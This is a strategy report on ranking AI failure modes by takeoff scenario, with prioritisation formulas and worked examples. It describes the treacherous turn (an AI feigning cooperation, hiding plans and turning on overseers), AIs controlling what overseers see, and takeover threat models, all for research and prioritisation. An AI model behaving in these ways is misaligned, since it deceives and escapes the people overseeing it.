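# Ranking AI failure modes by the development scenarios in which they would matter

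## Why some AI risks depend on how AI develops

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI usually work from specific accounts of how the harm would happen. Many of those accounts assume a particular path of development, such as AI improving very suddenly or one developer being far ahead of everyone else. Nobody knows which path AI will take, and researchers cannot work on every danger at once, so they have to rank them. An unsolved danger may then fall in the ranking because the path it seemed to require has come to look unlikely.

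A well-known example is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its overseers once it is strong enough to succeed. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test a new AI in a sealed environment and find that it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and it begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals. In one variant, the AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

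A treacherous turn ends in catastrophe only if several conditions hold. The AI must go from too weak to win to strong enough to win before it, or a similar but less careful AI, exposes the deception. No rival AI or government can be strong enough to resist when it acts. Its developers must also not have had the chance to learn from a smaller failure of the same kind. These conditions are more plausible if capability rises suddenly, so people who came to expect gradual progress had a reason, though not necessarily a good one, to worry less about a treacherous turn.

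### Speed, jumps and leads

A *failure mode* is a specific way AI development could cause severe harm. Its *enabling scenario* is the course of development that the people who discuss the failure mode think is necessary for that harm to occur. They can be wrong about this.

In this report, *takeoff* means the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, as it does in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Bostrom used different thresholds. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, he called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by the first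 definition but moderate by his, so an old remark that a fast takeoff is unlikely may rule out less than it seems to.

A *discontinuity* is a large jump in capability that one would not have expected from the growth of inputs (computing power, data, research effort). Progress can therefore be fast without being discontinuous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate it grows 32-fold in just under three years. That is fast by almost any standard, but the computing power used to train leading models was also growing four- to sixfold a year, and anyone who extended the curve would have predicted the gain. A 32-fold gain from one model to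 the next, with no matching growth in inputs, would be a discontinuity.

Progress can also speed up without a discontinuity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The study measured progress over time, so whether the acceleration also counts as a discontinuity depends on how much extra computing power and research went into those models.

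Bostrom's own rough equation, which the notes in *Superintelligence 6* reproduce, helps to keep the two apart:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate of progress is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. If optimization power grows because more people or chips are added, or because AI systems start contributing, progress speeds up for reasons that an observer of the inputs could have noticed. A discontinuity occurs if recalcitrance suddenly collapses, say because one missing insight makes the remaining problems easy to solve, and the same inputs yield far more progress than anyone expected.

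Four more terms describe the state of the world around the AI. *Single-project dominance* means that one developer or AI system is far ahead of all the others. At the extreme, it becomes a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. In a *multipolar* world, several actors or AI systems hold comparable power. A *compute overhang* is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI, so capability could rise quickly once somebody does. Bostrom gave an overhang as one reason to expect a rapid takeoff, but one participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* doubted that developers would leave cheap and useful hardware idle until human-level AI arrived.

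### Three steps that lean on a jump

Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) is the clearest early attempt to trace which arguments depend on which scenario. He wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in February 2019 and published it unrevised that May, warning that it had significant flaws. On his reading, the argument of *Superintelligence* locates the danger in alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. It also assumes a discontinuity and concludes that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, is likely. The assumption of a discontinuity supports this conclusion through three separate steps.

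One such risk is that an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower everyone else. To do this it has to be far stronger than the next-strongest AI, and it is hard to see how such a gap could open if all developers advance gradually together. In her reading group notes *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) explains Bostrom's reasoning in terms of time. Leading projects in the past have been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. With a six-month lead and a takeoff that lasts one month, the leader finishes before the follower starts. If takeoff lasts ten years instead, the leader is never more than a twentieth of the way ahead, assuming both move at a steady pace. In a guest contribution to those notes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity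 to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely.

Strictly, though, this step requires a takeoff that is short compared with the lead, which could happen without a discontinuity. Grace noted that extremely fast progress would have much the same effect as an abrupt jump, and that a project could also pull away by growing consistently faster than its rivals for a while. Adamczewski's label is therefore a little too narrow here, because ruling out a jump relative to inputs does not rule out a decisive lead.

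The pace of AI development also affects how much engineers can learn by trial and error. They mostly make technologies safe by watching them fail on a small scale and fixing what went wrong. If an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a single leap, its designers can't recover from the first serious failure, so they have to get everything right in advance. Gradual progress gives them failures to learn from, but how much this helps is debatable. An obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and owners may keep running a system that is only roughly aligned if it is useful enough.

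The treacherous turn also seems to depend on a discontinuity. Without one, Adamczewski argued, we would expect less capable systems to try to deceive their overseers and fail, which would put everyone on guard. But the dependence is weaker than it seems. Bostrom's own story begins with years and decades in which AI improves gradually, driverless vehicles crash less as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. His story requires a sudden change in *behaviour*, and a sudden change in capability may not be the only way to cause one.

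By 2019, other arguments that did not rely on a discontinuity in AI development had become prominent. Christiano and Grace still focused on alignment but assumed gradual progress. They argued that if people deploy AI throughout the economy before they know how to align it, human values will slowly lose influence over the future. This argument depends on the gap between AIs and humans and doesn't require any single AI to outclass the others. Adamczewski observed that Christiano and Grace did not seem committed to calling the result an existential catastrophe. Other writers set alignment aside and worried that people would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode things people value. Adamczewski thought that none of these newer arguments depended crucially on a discontinuity, that most were less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the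 harms outside alignment would rarely be existential in scale.

Older concerns about AI tend to depend on a sudden jump in its abilities and newer ones tend not to, but there are exceptions. One early worry, whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its original goals, does not depend on a jump. The fear of an arms race is newer, but a race is fiercest when the competitors expect a sudden jump to reward whoever gets there first, and that expectation makes the race dangerous even if no jump occurs.

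### Which concern needs which scenario

Between 2014 and 2021, researchers wrote several fairly detailed stories about AI systems taking over. Besides Christiano, the main writers were Andrew Critch, who described economies that run without human control, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked whether one AI could still win after a gradual start. Three variables are enough to distinguish the stories: whether capability jumps, whether one AI or many end up in control, and what goals the AIs have. The table omits the goals where they don't affect the scenario and adds the other conditions the stories depend on. It is a historical record of the discussion as it stood in 2021.

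| Concern | Pace of progress | In control at the end | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI becomes superintelligent and takes over (the classic story from *Superintelligence*) | Sudden jump | One AI | Few; the world can look much as it did in 2014 |
| AIs divide up the economy and exhaust what humans need to live (Critch) | Jump within months | Several AIs | Capabilities spread before one AI can win |
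| A slower version of the same outcome (Critch) | Gradual | Many AIs | Very strong competitive pressure |
| AIs pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want (Christiano) | Gradual | Many AIs | Strong competitive pressure |
| AIs learn to control what their overseers see (Christiano) | Gradual | Many AIs | Competition, and quick fixes that hide the problem |
| AIs seek influence, behave well for a time, then break away (Christiano) | Gradual | Many AIs | Usually a war, disaster or cyberattack that leaves people vulnerable |
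| One AI buys more hardware, improves faster and pulls ahead (Kokotajlo) | Fast, but no jump | One AI | A lead that feeds on itself |

Only two of the seven stories require a sudden jump in AI progress. In Kokotajlo's story, a single project comes to dominate without such a jump, so doubting that jumps will happen is not in itself a reason to doubt that one project could dominate. Researchers who focus on the gradual stories rather than the sudden ones must make a different assumption. In most of the gradual stories, misaligned AIs cause small and medium-sized accidents along the way, so there must be some reason why companies and governments keep deploying them. The usual explanation is competition, which has to be fiercer the more accidents there are.

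Experts at the time disagreed about which scenario was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. In August 2020, an online survey went to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused such a catastrophe, they divided the probability among the classic takeover by a single AI, two of Christiano's gradual stories, war, deliberate misuse and "other". The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) Individual answers varied widely. Almost two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less, but every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

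The survey also found the shift that Adamczewski had described, with 69% of respondents saying they had lowered their estimate for the classic takeover since their first year in the field. They may still have believed in a fast takeoff. The shares had to add up to a fixed total, so respondents who had come to fear other scenarios more would have had to lower this one. The figures are also more than six years old and predate ChatGPT. Newer figures are scarce, and according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which reports a later survey of AI experts, data were still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

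### Two errors and four questions

Anyone who ranks failure modes by scenario may spend years on a danger that never arises, or neglect one that does. The first error takes people away from other useful work, which matters in a small field and is why "take everything seriously" is a poor policy. The second may do much more harm, and people may discover it only when it is too late to start the missing work.

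The second error usually rests on the reasoning that a failure mode can wait because it needs a certain scenario and that scenario is unlikely. This reasoning can fail in three ways. The scenario may happen anyway. It may stay unlikely but still deserve attention, because a low probability has to be weighed against how much good the work would do if the scenario arrived. Many people who prepared for a discontinuity put its probability below one half. Or the failure mode may never have needed the scenario, so it can appear in a world that everybody thought was safe from it. This last mistake is the hardest to notice, because the forecast about AI development can still be correct.

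Four questions help to tell these possibilities apart in any particular case:

1. What exactly was the concern?
2. Which scenario did people say it needed, and did it really need it?
3. Who set it aside or gave it less weight, when, and for what stated reason?
4. Has that reasoning held up by December 2026?

Answering the third question requires a dated statement from the person or organisation concerned, or an admission that none has been found. A general claim that "the field" abandoned an idea is not enough, because Adamczewski found it unclear which arguments motivated the people he was writing about, and the most popular arguments in a field can change because new people join it, even if nobody changes their mind. The fourth question has two parts because the harm, or early signs of it, may have arrived by another route even if the scenario did not occur.

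## How to weigh a scenario's probability against the good that work can do in it

A scenario's probability is only one of three things that determine how much work on it is worth. A simple ranking rule multiplies them:

value of extra work = probability of the scenario × risk reduction per unit of work in it × value of what is saved

The last two terms together are the work's *leverage*, the good that a unit of work does if the scenario happens. Risk reduction is measured in percentage points, so cutting a risk from 40% to 36% counts four times as much as cutting one from 2% to 1%.

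Some failure modes can occur in more than one scenario. The value of working on one of them is found by multiplying each scenario's probability by the good the work would do in it, then adding the results. Suppose a year of work on the treacherous turn removes two units of risk if takeoff is fast and half a unit if it is slow. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 20% and a slow one 80%, each scenario contributes 0.4 units, for a total of 0.8. Somebody who thinks that a treacherous turn needs a fast takeoff will count only the first contribution and so value the work at half the correct total.

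### Why neglected scenarios count for more

Risk reduction per unit of work is usually the hardest term to estimate. It depends on *neglectedness*, meaning how little work others will do on a problem before it becomes critical, because the tenth researcher tends to add more than the thousandth. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) turns this into a formula for problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude. The expected benefit of work on such problems grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, as Cotton-Barratt also argued in a series of posts on research priorities.

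The logarithm comes from ignorance about the difficulty. Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 10 million researcher-years to solve, and that each of the six tenfold ranges in between is equally likely to contain the true figure. Increasing the total from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then has a one-in-six chance of solving the problem. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 also has a one-in-six chance, but takes ten times as much extra work. The chance that one more year makes the difference therefore falls in proportion to the total:

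chance that one more year solves the problem ≈ constant / total work by the critical date

The total work on a problem includes everything people will have done by the time the solution is needed, even work that nobody has started yet. If a danger arrives early or without warning, others have less time to join in, so the total stays small and each extra year of work does more good.

### A worked example

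Take two concerns, one about a fast takeoff and one about a slow takeoff. The fast scenario has a probability of 20%, and researchers will have put 1,000 researcher-years into its problem by the critical date. The slow scenario has a probability of 80% and 10,000 researcher-years. Assume that the two problems are equally hard and that solving either would save equally much. The constant and the value of what is saved then cancel out, and only probability divided by total work remains:

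fast takeoff: 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.0002

slow takeoff: 0.80 / 10,000 = 0.00008

An extra year of work on the fast-takeoff concern is worth 2.5 times as much as one on the slow-takeoff concern, because the slow scenario is four times as likely but its problem will get ten times as much work. The ranking flips if the odds of a fast takeoff fall below one to ten, a probability of about 9%, which is also the fast-takeoff problem's share of all the work. With logarithmic returns and equal difficulty, a scenario is neglected whenever its share of the work is smaller than its share of the probability. The advantage shrinks as researchers switch to the fast-takeoff concern, and if the probabilities stay the same, the two concerns tie when its total reaches 2,500 researcher-years.

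Differences in difficulty matter less than one might expect. In Cotton-Barratt's fuller model, the benefit of an extra year depends on how many orders of magnitude a problem's possible difficulty spans. An extra year does half as much good for a problem with a span of six orders of magnitude as for one with a span of three. Even if that factor of two counted against the fast-takeoff concern, that concern would still be ahead by 1.25 to 1.

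The shape of the returns matters much more, and Cotton-Barratt warned that his models' results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The table repeats the example with two other shapes.

| Benefit grows with | Value of fast-takeoff work compared with slow-takeoff work | Probability of fast takeoff at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| the logarithm of total work | 2.5 times | 9% |
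| the square root of total work | 0.8 times | 24% |
| total work, in direct proportion | 0.25 times | 50% |

If returns do not diminish at all, neglectedness doesn't matter and the likelier scenario is the better one to work on. Square-root returns are a plausible middle case, and *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* uses them to simulate different ways of dividing a fixed budget. Under square-root returns, a planner who controls the whole budget does best by giving each scenario a share proportional to the square of its probability. If the fast scenario has a 20% probability and the other has 80%, the fast scenario would get about 6% of the budget, compared with 20% under logarithmic returns. When stakes and difficulty are equal, neither assumption about returns justifies giving an unlikely scenario most of the *total* effort, so the case for working on it next depends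 on others having given it too little.

Early work can also turn out to be irrelevant, because researchers have to guess what the AI will look like. The estimated value of the work should therefore be multiplied by the share expected to stay useful. If only 40% of today's fast-takeoff work stays useful and all of the slow-takeoff work does, the fast-takeoff figure falls to 0.4 × 0.0002 = 0.00008 and the two concerns tie. Only the ratio of the two shares affects the comparison, so if half of the slow-takeoff work were wasted as well, the concerns would tie when 20% of the fast-takeoff work stayed useful.

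It isn't obvious which concern to discount more. People preparing for AI that arrives in two years can study systems much like the ones that will matter, which favours early scenarios, while people preparing for a sudden jump caused by an unknown insight have no such systems to study. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to make all such discounts smaller. People could eventually hand an unfinished project to AI systems that do research, and a half-finished plan would help direct them. This requires AI good enough to continue the work and enough time to use it before the danger arrives, which a fast takeoff might not leave.

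### When work today attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt used his formula to compare AI that arrives "soon" (within two decades of 2015) with AI that arrives "later" (in the five decades after that). The median estimates from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it came soon, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

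The individual answers varied too much for that figure to be reliable. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, which makes later work about eight times as valuable as earlier work, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought better estimates would be valuable, because using a different person's answers might reverse the result.

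This first model also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work grows exponentially because existing work leads to more. Someone who adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem therefore raises every later total by 1% too. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so the comparison depends on past work instead of future work. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work so far, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, making work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

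Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion from the two models was that work on neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical one in the other. He also thought the models weakly favoured more work on the soon scenario, and that work on the later one was useful mainly for attracting further work.

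In the worked example, the second model can reverse the ranking. If the fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff concerns have received equal work so far, the slow-takeoff concern ranks higher by four to one, because the two then differ only in probability. Reality probably lies between the two models. Founding a research field or training students is closer to the second, while a technical result that few people will build on is closer to the first.

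Cotton-Barratt also gave a social reason why people may neglect unlikely scenarios. If a scenario has a 1% probability, in most of the other 99% of cases it will look in hindsight as though it never had a chance. Few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards, even if it was a good bet when they started.

### Technical work and strategy

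A year before that report, Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, applied the same reasoning to takeoff speed. They expected a slow takeoff to go better. Researchers would see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. The danger would also look imminent to the public, and support for safety work might then reach the level of support for work on climate change, with perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They also thought a slow takeoff was more likely to lead to a multipolar world, where a treacherous turn by one AI would matter less.

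These claims strengthen the case for preparing for a fast takeoff. If the slow scenario in the worked example attracted a hundred times as much work as the fast one, rather than ten times, fast-takeoff work would be worth 25 times as much as slow-takeoff work. It would remain more valuable unless the probability of a fast takeoff fell below about 1%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore thought it reasonable for technical safety researchers to *condition* on a fast takeoff, meaning to plan as though it were certain. They described this as a hedge, which researchers could adopt without thinking a fast takeoff likely or desirable.

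They rejected the same shortcut for strategy, because strategic decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

p × (chance of a good outcome if takeoff is fast) + (1 − p) × (chance of a good outcome if takeoff is slow)

Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff is 20%, and the chance of a good outcome is 50% if takeoff is fast and 80% if it is slow. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 74%. A policy that lowers the probability of a fast takeoff by one percentage point raises the overall chance by 0.3 points. Technical work on the fast scenario would have to raise the chance of a good outcome there by 1.5 points to achieve as much. Someone who plans as though a fast takeoff were certain will overlook the policy.

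Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than a system with a clearer design, which would make it a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff, and people concerned about safety had argued against it for that reason. But an AI that is hard to understand may also find it hard to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They therefore thought that people should perhaps prefer neuromorphic AI after all.

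Technical work is not always clearly separate from strategy, because it can also change p. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that safety researchers gave much of their attention to self-improving AI, and worried that discussing how powerful such designs could be would encourage developers to build them. Conditioning on a fast takeoff is therefore a safe shortcut only for work that barely changes its probability.

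The argument in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay also assumes that extra work would make a difference in the neglected scenario. On a forum where they posted the essay, a reader asked whether the conclusion depended on how hard alignment was. If researchers knew roughly how much work alignment takes, the chance of success might follow an S-shaped curve, with almost no gain from early work, a steep rise in the middle and little gain at the end. A fast-takeoff scenario with very little work could then sit on the flat early part, where another hundred researcher-years would achieve nothing. The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because the arguments about alignment's difficulty were too weak to place the curve with any confidence. That is a fair reply while nobody understands the problem well. It gets weaker as researchers learn more about what a solution would take, and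 it doesn't justify work on a scenario where they have good reason to think any solution would come too late.

### How much others will do anyway

Cotton-Barratt and Ord looked for the scenario with too little safety work. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), Tobias Baumann began with the scenario he found most likely and asked what it left for a small group of altruists to do. He leaned towards a scenario in which advanced AI is relatively far off, takeoff is slow, and AI is spread through the economy with no single agent in control. In that world, he argued, companies would have to make their AI safe because failures would be costly and customers or regulators would demand it. Governments might also spend heavily after a shock like the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Extra technical work by altruists would then add little, and he thought work on policy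 or on spreading altruistic values might do more good.

Baumann asked three questions to connect scenarios to strategy. The first is whether controlling a superintelligent AI is the central problem, which is doubtful if AI develops like an economy. The second is how much technical work others will do, adjusted for its quality. This corresponds to total work in the ranking rule. The third is how certain anyone can be about the form AI will take, which corresponds to the rule's discount for irrelevance. He became "mildly sceptical" of technical work on control, but still considered it a reasonable choice, partly because his forecast might be wrong.

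He pointed out an important exception to his own reasoning. Others may do a great deal of safety work without touching a particular problem, or they may rely on methods that stop working once AI becomes capable enough. The total in the ranking rule must therefore include only work on the failure mode in question. If only a tenth of the 10,000 researcher-years in the slow scenario bears on the failure mode that matters there, the relevant total is 1,000, and the slow-takeoff concern ranks higher by four to one. A company has strong reasons to fix an AI that annoys its customers, but weaker reasons to look for a fault that shows up only when the AI could escape control. So even a correct forecast that industry will spend heavily on safety can be a poor reason to set a particular concern aside.

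Two people with the same forecasts can also rank the same failure modes differently because they have different goals. Baumann, for example, mainly wanted to prevent outcomes with enormous amounts of suffering, and he expected fewer people to work on this than on giving AI human values.

### What a rescued future is worth

So far we have assumed that what is saved has the same value in every scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, drops that assumption. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development on its own: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The scenarios also differ in takeoff speed, because Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI reaches this point later.

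Forethought divides the good that people can do into two kinds. *Takeover impact* comes from making it less likely that AI systems seize control:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

*Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better in the cases where no takeover happens, for example by preventing a group of people from using AI to stage a coup:

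trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding takeover

The good that work can do in a scenario differs between takeover impact and trajectory impact, so scenarios can rank differently on each. A high risk of takeover leaves more room for takeover impact but lowers trajectory impact, because improving the future only helps if people live to see it. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% in one scenario and 80% in another, the same improvement to the future would be worth 1.6 times as much in the second.

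Two contributors each estimated the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids control by fewer than 20 people, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, that it gives power to enough people with good values, and that it avoids later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. One contributor's estimates were 0.21 if full automation comes in 2027, 0.27 if it comes in 2035 and 0.14 if it comes in 2045. The other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their estimates for 2027 differ about fivefold, but the ranking depends only on the ratios between dates, which are much closer. By their estimates, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if full automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than in 2045.

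The upper end of the second range looks too high. The first contributor's four published probabilities for 2045 are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. With that correction, the future in the 2035 scenario is worth about 75% more than in the 2045 one. The order of the dates stays the same, but the contributors had little confidence in the judgements behind it. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Early scenarios lost value mainly because of the risk that a few people would take power, and late ones mainly because of the growing influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's.

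Given these ratios, and leaving aside how likely each scenario is, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario rather than the 2035 one only if they could reduce the risk by 30–50% more there. For example, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well clear that bar, because few people have their skills and there would be no time to train many more. Funders, by contrast, would struggle to make good use of tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. By 2035 there could be more organisations to fund, and perhaps a period when money could buy large amounts of reliable AI labour. The effective altruism community, which has funded much AI safety work, has historically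 grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Forethought therefore advises funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035, and tentatively advises people who work on trajectory impact to look towards 2045.

A researcher and a funder can agree on how likely and how dangerous each scenario is and still be right to prepare for different ones, because how much risk each can remove depends on their skills and resources. A single ranking for the whole field would hide these differences.

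### Weighting a scenario without believing in it

In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, criticized a line of thought that can look very similar to this one. He thought humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI were close to zero. Some people who agreed that things looked bad reasoned that they might as well act as though the unlikely assumption their plan depended on were true, since everybody would die anyway if it were false. Yudkowsky replied that they had stopped living in the real world. If humanity did survive, he expected it to be because of some surprise that nobody had planned for, and he thought the people best placed to use it would be those who had kept working on the situation as it actually was.

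He also objected, on practical grounds, that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact, usually without keeping count, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no probability. He added that plans in a new and difficult field nearly always work less well than they seem to on paper, and that desperate schemes can do harm or take resources from better work. In terms of the ranking rule, people who reason this way overstate both the probability of the scenario and how much their plan would reduce risk in it.

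The first objection does not apply to weighting by leverage, so long as people do it properly. The rule multiplies by the scenario's probability, so relying on an improbable assumption lowers a plan's value proportionally. Someone can work full-time on fast takeoff and still put its probability at 20%. Jeffrey Ladish made a similar point in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky. (In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing hand.) Ladish shared Yudkowsky's concern that people would lose the ability to face hard truths, but thought it possible to keep hope as a motive while acknowledging grim probabilities.

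In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving separates a scenario's probability from how much difference work can make in it. He starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough forecast of when the decisions that matter most for AI's effects will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. He then multiplies the first share by three, because early scenarios are more neglected and easier to target, and divides the last by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The period before 2029 gets the largest weight, although its forecast probability is still 15%.

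The weights can change a decision. Levin considers somebody who could start a policy job in 2027, or take a master's degree first and be 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. On the unweighted shares, the degree is slightly better over that period, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for starting immediately. On the weighted shares it is clearly worse, at about 60 against 87. Levin took the multipliers from an internal survey that had asked a slightly different question, and said that they might be completely wrong. But starting immediately would still be better with somewhat smaller multipliers, such as those implied by Forethought's estimates of what the future is worth, which would reduce an early advantage of three to one to about two to one.

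Even a correct weighting can lead to too much work on one scenario if many people apply it separately. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes betting on early AI from hedging against it, which means giving early scenarios somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. Ord strongly recommended that governments, civil society and academics hedge more, but suspected that people already working on AI risk might have started to bet. This fits his 2014 advice, because the advantage of working on a scenario shrinks as more people move to it. He also warned against using uncertainty as permission to pick a favourite forecast. For example, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot act as though it won't, even though experts also consider that outcome credible.

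Yudkowsky's warning about repeated assumptions is the most useful part of his objection, because additional assumptions are easy to miss. Suppose a researcher decides to work on the fast-takeoff concern and correctly estimates the scenario's probability at 20%. The proposed method works only if a single project is in the lead, which has a probability of 50% given a fast takeoff. It also requires an AI whose goals people can read from its internal workings (30%, given the first two conditions) and a developer willing to delay a release to use the method (30%, given the other three). The probability that all four conditions hold is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%. If the researcher still enters 20% in the ranking rule, the plan looks more than twenty times as good as it is.

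In the worked example, it takes much less than that to change the answer. The fast-takeoff concern stays ahead only while the extra assumptions have a combined probability above 40%, the same threshold as for work that turns out to be irrelevant. Two independent assumptions at 60% each have a combined probability of 36%, which is too low. Assumptions that tend to come true together reduce the combined probability less. For example, if a fast takeoff made it 90% likely that one project would lead, assuming such a lead would hardly affect the ranking. But a fast takeoff doesn't make it more likely that a developer will agree to wait, and may well make it less likely.

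## Sudden takeoff and AI that improves itself

One of the oldest worries about advanced AI is that its abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them and correct mistakes. This could happen in a very fast takeoff, which in most accounts results from AI taking over the work of improving AI.

The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1959. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, quotes his prediction that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion", after which people could leave all scientific problems to machines. Good also expected little warning, because he thought a "mechanical brain" would probably not be very useful until it was near the critical size. The world would therefore, in his view, pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great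 many excellent ones.

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed five things that could make progress abrupt: cascades, in which one advance leads to the next; cycles, in which a process feeds its own growth; insight; recursion, in which an AI improves its own ability to make improvements; and unknown unknowns. Bostrom describes a similar possibility, a collapse in recalcitrance, in which finding one missing idea makes the remaining problems easy.

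These accounts mix two scenarios. In the first, an unexpected insight would cause a discontinuity. In the second, a loop in which AI does AI research increases research effort, which can make progress extremely fast without a discontinuity. The best-known objections from 2018 onwards apply mainly to the first scenario.

### Why a jump from nowhere came to seem unlikely

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) raised an influential objection to sudden takeoff. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would bring economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the better version would. The better version would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, and it would be only a small improvement on what came before.

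Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still seem very fast to most people. He called a takeoff slow if world output finished doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. He expected the whole process to take only a few years and warned that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance.

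People who expected a sudden jump often pointed out that humans have far more advanced technology than chimpanzees, even though their brains are broadly similar. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, whereas developers try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage. The gap between the species may therefore have appeared because selection began to favour a new ability, which would make it little evidence about AI that developers have been trying to make useful all along.

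Another objection was that self-improvement should change the shape of the curve. In the discussion of the essay, one reader answered that by the time an AI can design better chips by itself, people will already have put enormous effort into improving chips and will be using narrower AI to look for other things to improve. Algorithms are a harder case because a new method can sometimes cut the work a problem needs by a factor of a hundred or more. If such a method were the last thing needed for self-improving AI, progress could be abrupt. Christiano knew of no such breakthrough with a large economic effect, and said that even one would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff.

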